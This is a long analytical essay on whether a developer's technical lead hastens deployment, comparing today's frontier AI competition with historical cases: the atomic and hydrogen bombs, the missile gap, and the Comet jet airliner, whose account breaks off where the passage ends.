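# When a technical lead speeds up deployment: precedents from the atomic bomb to frontier AI

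## What a technical lead is and how it can change the timing of deployment

A technical lead is the time a rival would need to reach a developer's current capability. Deployment means putting a technology to real use, whether by the public, a few chosen customers or the developer's own staff. A developer with a one-year lead could apparently spend that year looking for faults and still be first. Some leaders have done so, but others have deployed a technology sooner than was prudent, even though they believed they were ahead.

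The puzzle is older than computing, but in 2026 it became a practical question for the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* starts from a claim by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wants AI development to slow down. Amodei holds that US companies' lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

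### What being ahead is worth

Suppose a hypothetical company, Alder, finishes a model in January, and its nearest rival, Birch, will have an equally capable one in July. Alder's lead is six months. Thorough testing would take four months, so Alder could test its model, release it in May and still be two months ahead. But Alder's managers can only act on their perceived lead, the lead they believe they have. If they think Birch will be ready in March, they may cut testing to six weeks even though they have time for all four months. If they think Birch needs until December, they may add a second round of tests and be surprised when Birch catches up in July.

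In this example, Alder is the leader and Birch is a follower, which means a developer that is behind but still trying to win. If Alder's engineers start using the model in January to help build the next one, that counts as internal deployment, even though nobody outside Alder has seen the model.

Whether that two-month lead matters depends on first-mover advantage, the extra gain that goes to whoever deploys first. Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) traced it to three sources: technological leadership, early possession of scarce assets, and the cost to buyers of switching to a latecomer. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* (2010) added network effects, where customers prefer the product that other people already use. Lieberman argued that a pioneer cannot hold its position without at least one of these. Followers, however, can benefit from copying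 the pioneer's research and avoiding its mistakes.

The evidence for a first-mover advantage is weaker than commonly assumed. The UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes four decades of studies that failed to settle whether it exists. In one of them, Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla found that pioneers do better in markets that evolve slowly and see few important technical advances. Frontier AI is nearly the opposite kind of market. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) based their whole analysis of competitive pressure on at least a moderate first-mover advantage, but conceded that it might not exist. If it doesn't, a company has much less reason for preemption, which is deploying earlier than it would like so that a rival does not get there first.

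### How a developer estimates its lead

The most systematic way to measure a lead is to use benchmarks, which are standard tests. The analyst finds when the leader's models first reached the rival's current best score. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, uses this method and estimates that China's best models are six and a half months behind America's.

Other estimates of the gap differ. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, cites an estimate by Mozilla of three to six months for open-weight models (models that anyone can download, as many Chinese ones are), one by the research group Epoch AI of six to seven months between two particular models, and a possible widening to nine. The spread partly reflects real changes, such as tighter controls on chips, and partly changes in measurement, because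 the firm Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index and Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests. As recently as July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the gap was narrowing.

Benchmarks also compare only the models that outsiders can test. Scores therefore understate the ability of a rival with a stronger model in-house, and overstate that of a rival that has tuned its models to the tests. Developers must otherwise rely on intelligence reports, hiring and rumour, which are worse evidence. For instance, Qian cites research that found 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025, even though commentators point to prominent researchers who have moved back to China. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (*Bulletin of the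 Atomic Scientists*, 2022) quotes the AI expert Missy Cummings, who points out that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily, and that others may then spend heavily to match an ability that nobody has.

### Why a leader might hurry

The simplest explanation for why a lead would speed up deployment is that the lead shrinks whether or not anyone uses it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). This argument is incomplete, because a month spent on testing also uses the lead. It favours early deployment only if deployment wins something that outlasts the lead, such as customers who will not switch or a model that speeds up work on the next one. It therefore depends on first-mover advantage and is only as strong as the case for it.

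A leader may also take its superior knowledge as proof that its product is safe. Askell and colleagues warn that companies over-confident about their systems will under-invest in reducing risk, and a leader has more grounds for confidence than most because it has just done what nobody else could. But knowing how to make a system work doesn't mean knowing how it fails, and a leader is in some ways worse placed than a follower to learn this, because it has nobody else's accidents to study.

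A developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can come to see its own speed as a safety measure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the right choices by developers can make the risks of AI "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). He thinks only this theory can justify Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front in order to pull others toward better practice. Amodei denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and his essay also proposes legal speed limits, so he is not a pure example of a developer who favors haste.

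A leader may also underestimate its lead. If it believes a follower is two months behind when the true figure is eight, it will behave as if it had almost no lead. Qian argues that this error has become chronic in the US view of China. Evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet the belief that China is catching up persists because people also consider electricity, talent and data, which Qian thinks matter little to the frontier in the short run. If losing the lead would be a disaster and skipping some tests would do much less harm, a sensible person who is unsure will assume that the rival is close, but that assumption is then very hard to dislodge.

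Finally, an organisation built for speed tends to keep going. It has hired for speed, promised dates to customers and investors, and promoted the people who shipped. If the threat that justified the hurry recedes, nobody in particular has the job of noticing. This explanation is the hardest to prove from outside, because the organisation can nearly always point to some rival. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe how the process can reinforce itself, because each side takes the other's investment as new evidence that the contest is real and urgent. They also suspect that for some laboratories the race is "a convenient alibi".

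### Why a leader might wait

On the other side there is one consideration, and it is a strong one: the leader can afford to wait. Askell and colleagues, drawing on economic work about research contests with no end point, note that the wider the gap between the front-runner and the company in second place, the less incentive the front-runner has to trade safety for speed. (Formal race models test this intuition under various assumptions.)

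Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He looks to coordination between companies and governments to provide that time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. A lead of six or seven months is too short for either slowdown. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic, acting alone, has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

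A leader that delays deployment may lose less of its lead than the length of the delay, though, because a follower's pace depends partly on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones so closely. One way they follow is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. In the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that without distillation a gap of three to six months could almost double. Suppose that following closely saves Chinese laboratories six months, and that American companies hold back each new model for six months longer. The Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from,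 and the gap might hardly change.

These estimates are untested, but they support the claim in the title of tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. Someone deciding whether to wait needs to know how large the gap would be if the leader slowed down, and today's gap is only a rough guide to that. The estimates are also reassuring only about followers that depend on the leader, not about a rival that is level with it and doing its own research.

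### Leaders that hurry and followers that hurry

A follower has an obvious reason to hurry because it is behind. Much of the evidence people offer about AI companies cutting corners concerns followers, so it cannot show how having a lead affects deployment.

The two are easy to confuse because one company can be both. In late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model on Artificial Analysis's index, at 65 points. The best Chinese model had 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. The size of Anthropic's lead therefore depended on the rival. It could truthfully claim to be many months ahead of China, but it was much less far ahead of its American competitors. If it rushed a release that month, those closer rivals would be the likelier reason.

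Only some explanations for haste depend on having a lead. Fear of wasting a lead and confidence from superior knowledge both come from being ahead. A mistaken belief about a rival, or the momentum of a fast organisation, would push a developer with no lead just as hard. In those cases the lead did not cause the hurry, though it also failed to prevent it.

### Whether "race" is the right word

The law professors Arbel and Tokson object to describing AI development as a race. They see no finish line, only a continuing competition in which the leader gains modest and temporary rewards. Knowledge also leaks through published papers, staff who change jobs, distillation and theft, so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Their best example is o1, the model with which OpenAI showed in September 2024 that giving a model more computation while it answers could greatly improve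 its reasoning. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last. Those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have held for decades because they depend on factories and on craft knowledge that is hard to copy. The more serious objection is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. If that compounds fast enough, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it, and the race would have something like a finish line after all. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to prevent this. They wrote in May 2026. By September, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer,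 mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He is not a neutral witness, because he runs an AI company, but the question looks more open than it did in the spring.

In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), Jeffrey Ding argues more broadly that countries have gained economic power less by inventing a technology first than by spreading it through many industries, which can take decades. A company could accept this argument and still hurry a release planned for next month.

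The objection seriously weakens the idea that somebody must win, but it has less effect on developers' incentives. Askell and colleagues observe that developers in a contest without an end still have reason to speed up to stay ahead, especially when the gap is small. People who believe they are in a race also act on that belief, even if it is wrong.

### Three questions, and a warning about famous cases

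To find out which explanation fits a particular episode, one needs answers to three questions:

1. How large did the developer believe its lead to be, and how large was it?
2. What did the developer bring forward or skip?
3. What did its rivals do next?

A large difference between the lead a developer believed it had and its real lead suggests that it misjudged its rival. The steps it skipped show what it gave up for speed, which may be a safety test or nothing important. The rivals' next moves help to show whether the developer gained anything by hurrying, and whether the rivals learned how to catch up from the release itself.

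The choice of cases can bias the conclusions. In research on first-mover advantage, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found in 1993 that nearly half of market pioneers had failed and vanished from the records, so researchers were counting successful followers as pioneers. Histories of dangerous technologies overrepresent failures instead, because people write books about launches that ended in disaster but few about launches that were postponed, or were rushed and turned out fine. A collection of famous cases would therefore make haste look more common and more harmful than it is.

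Including leaders that waited partly solves this problem. It allows a comparison between developers that used their lead to go slowly and those that did not, but it cannot show how often each happens, because nobody has a full list of cases to sample from. Lieberman cautions that a pioneering firm that prospered may have owed its success to skills it already had. Similarly, a leader that waited may have had little to gain by being first, in which case its restraint is poor evidence of what a developer with more at stake would do.

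## The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the missile gap, 1939 to 1962

Between 1939 and 1962 the United States hurried to build the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the intercontinental missile, each time because it feared a rival. Governments have since released many of the memos and intelligence estimates, and historians know roughly what the rivals had, so they can compare fairly directly the lead that American officials believed in with the real one.

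### Germany's bomb project

In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the experiment that revealed nuclear fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus. Each split releases neutrons that can split more nuclei, so a chain reaction might power a bomb. In August Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt of this possibility. German Army Ordnance started uranium research within weeks.

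Many physicists believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum. They believed this partly because Germany had started early and had quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant damaged by Allied commandos and bombers, according to HistoryNet. The plant made heavy water, which is used in one type of reactor.

The fear peaked in the middle of 1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, that German bombs might be falling in 1943, a year before American ones were ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work, but he assumed that German physicists knew what he knew and might have started sooner. The assumption also helped his case for a faster American programme.

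Germany had by then largely decided not to try to build a bomb. Until late 1941 its armies were winning without new weapons, as PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* explains. When the conflict became a war of attrition, Army Ordnance asked its scientists for the first time when it could expect nuclear weapons. They replied that a bomb was possible in principle but would take huge resources and would not be ready soon. Army Ordnance kept the work at laboratory scale. Mark Walker's *Hitler’s Atomic Bomb* adds that it then passed the project to a civilian research council, since no bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. According to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, armaments minister Albert Speer raised the matter again in June 1942, but Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, was sceptical, and the idea went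 no further. The Germans also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed during the war.

German scientists never achieved a sustained chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did in December 1942. Accounts differ on how far the Germans got with enrichment, which raises the share of the rare type of uranium that a bomb needs. The Nuclear Museum says they had no method, while PBS credits them with significant enrichment of small samples. On either account, they were nowhere near a bomb. Germany and the United States had been roughly level until 1942, but Germany then stopped trying to win and was no longer a follower in the race.

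The Americans, meanwhile, brought forward almost everything. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, funded several methods of making bomb material at the same time and began building one enormous plant before its most important component worked. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) puts the project's spending in its peak year at 0.4% of American GDP.

### Why the work went on after the fear had gone

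The Allies learned only gradually that Germany had no serious bomb project. British intelligence had better sources than the Americans, including a spy in a German scientific publishing house, and by the end of 1943 it had concluded that the project was making no real progress. Heisenberg's movements were too easy to follow for a scientist building a secret weapon, and nobody could find the factories that a bomb would require. In January 1944 Groves agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but he refused to consider the question settled until all the evidence to the contrary had been explained. His caution was reasonable, because failing to find a secret project is weak evidence that none exists.

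Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, changed his mind sooner. In February 1944 he told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race. By June he was speaking of the race in the past tense. That November the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to seize German laboratories, papers and scientists, reached the university at Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, concluded from papers there that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one in any reasonable time. Groves seems not to have accepted this until the following spring, when the team had the German scientists in custody.

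His caution made sense as long as Hitler was the reason for the bomb. A mistake about Germany could have been catastrophic, while continuing the work mostly cost money. But by that reasoning only Germany's total defeat could end the race, and Groves already had other uses for the bomb in mind. Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this four decades later and did not vouch for the exact words. The *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), written two weeks before Germany surrendered, is at least consistent with his recollection. In it, Groves promised a quicker end to the war, and a much safer future if America kept its lead in atomic weapons.

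Rotblat had joined to stop Hitler from using a bomb. The American work took so long that he concluded Germany would not get there first. Late in 1944, when it was clear that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Belfield, quoting the former nuclear analyst Daniel Ellsberg, says that Rotblat was the only scientist to resign for this reason and that a threat of deportation silenced him. Rotblat mentions no such threat in his own account. He describes a security file containing accusations that he planned to pass secrets to the Soviets. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving.

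Rotblat also asked why others had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let somebody else decide what their work was for. The race had started the project, but none of these motives depended on who was ahead, so by 1945 the project could continue without a race.

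### The Franck Report's case for delay

On 11 June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government a report that argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) first argued that America would not stay ahead for long. It reasoned that the basic physics was common knowledge and that Soviet scientists, who had understood its implications in 1940, could repeat the American work within a few years. The West could not corner the world's uranium either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and surely had some. America's larger industry would give it more and better bombs, but a larger stockpile would not prevent a surprise attack.

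Franck and colleagues then argued that early use was unwise whether or not the world could agree to control the weapon. If agreement was possible, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it required. America would do better to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, and offer to give it up. If agreement was impossible, an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", so America should delay that demonstration as long as possible. They expected that in five or six years the country could build a substantial stockpile from common types of uranium and thorium. While America waited, rivals would have to decide whether to spend heavily without knowing that the bomb worked.

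The second half of this gives a purely selfish reason to wait, and it applies to much more than bombs. OpenAI gave its rivals the same kind of confirmation when it released o1.

The report had little chance of changing the decision. The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, had already considered and rejected a demonstration. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee worried that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move prisoners of war into the area, and that the new weapon would lose its shock value. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. By then American officials knew they were ahead of everyone, so this is a clearer case of a leader deploying early than the wartime race with Germany. However, their main stated reason was to end the war, not to keep a lead.

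Stalin made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority that same month, much as the Chicago scientists had feared. They did not know that Soviet spies had been reporting on the Manhattan Project for years. Because of that spying, holding back the bomb would have hidden less from Moscow than the scientists supposed, and would probably have delayed the Soviet program less.

### How long the American monopoly would last

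American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied widely. Groves told a public meeting in December 1945 that it was a problem for Americans' grandchildren. Official forecasts put it sooner. Atomic Archive reports the Interim Committee's view, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's later estimates.

| Date of forecast | Source of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
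| June 1945 | Interim Committee | An American lead of three to ten years in bomb factories |
| June 1945 | Franck and colleagues | Three or four years for rivals to overcome the head start, eight to ten to draw level |
| October 1946 | CIA | A Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 the earliest |
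| 24 August 1949 | CIA | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts. According to History News Network, the test came one to four years sooner than analysts had expected. The Chicago scientists knew how little of the work was secret, and their forecast was almost exactly right even though they had no secret intelligence about the Soviet Union.

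The CIA's analysts underestimated the Soviet uranium supply because they trusted geological surveys from before the war, which showed that the Soviet Union had little good ore. They also assumed that Soviet progress would follow the American timetable. But from early 1947 a source in a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. American factories made three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for extracting uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that the Soviets could not have that much ore, and kept their forecast. Steury thinks they also made too little allowance for spying, captured German scientists, and the great advantage of knowing for certain that a bomb could work.

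So within a decade the American government had overestimated one rival and underestimated another. In both cases analysts knew little about the rival and relied on their own country's experience instead. Compton assumed that Germany would make the same choices as America, and the CIA assumed that a country copying a proven weapon would take as long as the country that had invented it.

An American detection system picked up traces of the explosion in air samples. This was its 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111, according to the National Security Archive. President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

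### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test ended the American monopoly on atomic bombs, but the United States still led, with well over a hundred of them. Officials in Washington debated whether to respond with a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to fuse light nuclei and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons, put the question to its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The committee reported on 30 October 1949 that the weapon had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight members present advised against a crash programme. Six of them thought the United States should never build it. They argued that if the Soviets built one and used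 it, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made their refusal conditional on what other countries did. They wanted Truman to invite those countries to promise not to develop it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who cheated.

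On 31 January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. According to people who were there, he asked whether the Soviets could build one, and when his advisers said they could, he saw no choice. This was an unusually pure case of preemption, since nobody claimed that the Soviets were ahead and nobody knew how to make the weapon. The design then under study turned out not to work, and a workable one emerged only in 1951. Belfield points out that the leading scientists who had opposed the programme later joined it.

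A second chance to wait came in 1952, when the first full test of a hydrogen bomb was due in the Pacific on 1 November, three days before a presidential election. Bush, by then a member of a State Department panel on disarmament that Oppenheimer chaired, urged the government to postpone it. He thought that the next president should make such a large decision, and that the test would end the chance of the one agreement with Moscow that might work, a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Such a ban would need no inspectors, because each side could detect the other's explosions from far away. Once one side had tested, the other would be unlikely to agree to a ban before testing its own bomb.

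The proposal failed for several reasons. Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, rejected it outright. The United States was fighting in Korea, and Stalin had given no sign that he would accept a ban. A large task force was already in place on the test islands. Truman would have preferred the test to come after the election, and a member of the Atomic Energy Commission flew to the Pacific to see whether a short delay was practical. But the forecasters expected suitable weather on 1 November and could not promise it again soon. The device exploded on schedule with a force of about 10 megatons, several hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

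The lead turned out to be about three years. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb with some fusion fuel, which yielded about 0.4 megatons. Its design could not be scaled up to many megatons, and the United States had tested a pure fission bomb of 0.5 megatons in November 1952. The Soviets first tested a weapon of the modern two-stage type, which yielded 1.6 megatons, in November 1955. The lead is less clear if one counts only usable weapons. The American hydrogen device of 1952 weighed some 80 tons and needed its own refrigeration plant, while both Soviet bombs were small enough to drop from aircraft. A Pentagon official in late 1953 could honestly have believed that the Soviets were ahead in usable weapons.

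Postponing the 1952 test by a few months would therefore have done little harm. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, went further in *The Advisors* (1976). He argued that the United States could safely have followed the committee's original advice, because its fission bombs would have protected it while it caught up with any Soviet hydrogen bomb. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness. The Soviet programme was also under way before Truman made his decision. York and Sakharov can both be right, because waiting might have been safe for the United States without persuading the Soviet Union to wait as well.

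### Castle Bravo and the lithium that was supposed to do nothing

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb small enough to carry in an aircraft. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They knew more about hydrogen bombs than anyone else in the world, but a single gap in their knowledge caused the error.

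The easiest fusion reaction to start is between two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Tritium is scarce and decays within years, so the designers arranged for the bomb to make its own. The fuel was a solid compound of deuterium and lithium. When a neutron hits the lighter form of lithium, lithium-6, the nucleus breaks up into helium and tritium, and energy is released:

⁶Li + n → ⁴He + T + 4.8 MeV

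(MeV, a million electronvolts, is the usual unit of energy for nuclear reactions.) Natural lithium is more than 90% lithium-7, and the rest is the lighter lithium-6. Separating them is expensive, and the Bravo fuel was about 40% lithium-6 and 60% lithium-7. The designers assumed the lithium-7 would add little to the explosion.

It does behave that way when the neutrons are slow. But a neutron with more than about 2.8 MeV can break up lithium-7 too:

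⁷Li + n → ⁴He + T + n − 2.5 MeV

This reaction absorbs energy, but it produces a tritium nucleus and leaves a neutron free to react again. The neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion carry about 14 MeV, far more than the reaction needs, so once fusion began, the supposedly inert 60% of the lithium also supplied tritium. The extra tritium fused with deuterium and released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel. That uranium supplied most of the explosion's energy and much of its fallout.

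The fallout reached inhabited islands, including Rongelap, and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose 23 crew all developed radiation sickness. One of them died that September. This happened partly because of the yield and partly because the commanders went ahead even though the winds had become less favourable overnight.

No earlier test could have warned the designers about the lithium. The 1952 device had used liquid deuterium, which contains none, and no other country had a comparable weapon to learn from. Whether haste caused the mistake is less clear. A slower programme might have measured how lithium-7 responds to fast neutrons, or it might have made the same assumption and found out the same way. The United States was certainly in a hurry, and early in 1954 it built a handful of emergency hydrogen bombs before testing their designs.

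The test also revealed part of the bomb's design. Rotblat, who had moved into medical physics in London, worked out from the fallout on the *Lucky Dragon* that most of the bomb's energy had come from splitting uranium, and he published his conclusion in 1955.

### The missile gap

During the missile gap, the United States believed it was behind the Soviet Union. The Soviets announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. The first fully successful American ICBM test came in November 1958, so the Soviets did lead by more than a year in showing that such a missile could fly. American analysts then assumed that the Soviets would use this lead to build a large missile force.

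Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, read the secret forecasts. Belfield, citing Ellsberg's memoir, reports that the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, with thousands to follow. A force that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the country unable to strike back. The Gaither Report, written by a panel of outside experts for President Eisenhower, had warned of the same danger in November 1957. Ellsberg and a colleague, both in their twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

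The Army and the Navy doubted the high forecasts, but nobody could settle the matter without seeing the missile sites. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. In August 1960, Corona satellites began to return film of the rest. Belfield dates the lower estimate to 7 June 1961, but the estimate of that date still allowed for 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. The next estimate, on 21 September, cut the figure to 10 to 25. Ellsberg recalled that analysts had identified only four Soviet missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about 40.

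Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but his first ICBM was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, and he had chosen not to build many. He wanted to look strong without paying for a large missile force, but his bluff helped persuade the United States to build a very large one of its own.

That build-up continued after the gap disappeared. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs, and it kept that number while it moved to missiles with several warheads each. One reason was that the government classified the new estimate above Top Secret, which left much of the public case for more missiles intact. John Kennedy had also campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and after he won, the Air Force was asking for far more missiles than his government wanted to buy. Robert McNamara, his Secretary of Defense, gave another reason in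 a 1967 speech. Because missiles take years to build, he had planned against what the Soviets could build rather than what they had. He admitted that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed so large an arsenal.

On 21 October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech showing the Soviets that Washington had seen through their bluff. Belfield argues that the speech humiliated Khrushchev and treats the test of the Tsar Bomba nine days later, the largest nuclear explosion ever, as part of the immediate response. But Khrushchev had already announced on 17 October that a bomb of that size would end the current series of tests, so the dates do not support treating the test as a response. There is a better case for linking the speech to Cuba. Many historians think Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles there in 1962 partly because he had so few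 that could reach America from the Soviet Union. After that crisis the Soviet Union built the large ICBM force that American analysts had feared in 1957, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States.

### Were the two sprints mistakes?

Belfield calls the Manhattan Project and the ICBM build-up "sprints", and argues that both rested on the mistaken belief that a rival was sprinting too. Germany decided against a crash programme in 1942, and the Soviet Union decided against an early missile build-up in 1958, so the United States was largely racing itself. On his account, the main effect was to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner, the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade and ICBMs by around five years. He wrote the essay for people who work on AI, and fears that they will one day back a crash programme for AGI (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) because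 they believe China is running one when it may not be.

The most obvious reply is that there was a race for the atomic bomb for a while. A reader of the essay suggested that it lasted until 1942. Belfield partly agreed, but said the race was not intense, because Roosevelt approved serious funding only in October 1941, after much British prodding. This helps his case less than it seems to, because the United States committed to a full-scale effort within months of Germany deciding against one. The fear of a German bomb was therefore reasonable for most of the time before large-scale American funding began.

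Another reader thought that Belfield was judging with hindsight. The scientists could not tell whether Hitler was building a bomb, so they had to consider what would happen if he was, and a temporary German monopoly would have been about as bad as anything they could imagine. Belfield accepts this, and describes the atomic scientists as arguably right to begin, given what they knew. He finds it more striking that the work continued after the truth became known, in 1944 and again in 1961. That seems to me the stronger half of the essay.

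His estimates of how much earlier the sprints produced these weapons are weaker. His figure of a decade for the atomic bomb is a guess about a world without the wartime project, and the physics was already widely known in several countries. Eisenhower had given the ICBM programme the highest national priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, so the missile gap probably explains how many ICBMs the United States built better than it explains when it built them.

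Another objection is that two cases of an overestimated rival do not show that people usually overestimate rivals. In forecasting the Soviet atomic bomb, the CIA underestimated the Soviets. Belfield concedes that he offers a cautionary tale and not a general pattern, though he does have other examples. In the mid-1950s, American estimates put the number of Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets had 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in all, none of which could reach the continental United States.

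The two sprints are also less direct evidence than they seem of how a lead affects a developer. Compton and Ellsberg hurried because they thought their country was behind or soon would be. It was actually ahead, and knowing that would have removed their main reason to hurry. Truman, by contrast, knew he was ahead on the hydrogen bomb and hurried to stay there. Better intelligence about the Soviet programme might not have changed his mind, since the Soviets really were working on the weapon.

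Belfield advises being highly confident that a rival is sprinting before joining in. For AI, he suggests watching whether top researchers stop publishing, where computing hardware goes and what governments spend. British intelligence used similar signs in 1943, when it followed Heisenberg's movements and looked for factories. More than a year before Germany surrendered, it correctly concluded that Germany was not sprinting to build a bomb. Groves agreed that this was probably right but continued the American bomb project.

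## The Comet airliner, multiple-warhead missiles and recombinant DNA, 1949 to 1976

American officials often hurried to build bombs and missiles because they had misjudged a foreign rival. De Havilland, the British company that built the first jet airliner, had a real lead over its rivals but misjudged its own aircraft. The United States later deployed missiles with several warheads each, years before any other country could. In the early 1970s, a small group of American biologists who led the world in a new way of combining genes decided to stop some of their experiments.

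### The first jet airliner

De Havilland had built only military aircraft during the Second World War. When the war ended, it decided to build something more advanced than another conventional airliner, because its jet fighters had given it the experience to do so. It began to design the Comet in September 1946. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the government and the state airline, BOAC, agreed to buy Comets in January 1947 without waiting for a prototype. De Havilland could therefore prepare its factory while still designing the aircraft. The prototype flew on 27 July 1949, and BOAC began the world's first jet passenger service on 2 May 1952.

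The Comet had a large lead. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, its nearest competitor, the Avro Jetliner, first flew two weeks after the Comet but never reached production. Boeing had no jet in airline service until October 1958.

Jet engines made economic sense only if the Comet was very light and cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners. The cabin had to hold air at 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, a difference about 50% greater than usual. Every flight stretched the aluminium skin and then let it relax. Metal that is stretched and relaxed many times can crack under a load far too small to break it at once, a process engineers call fatigue.

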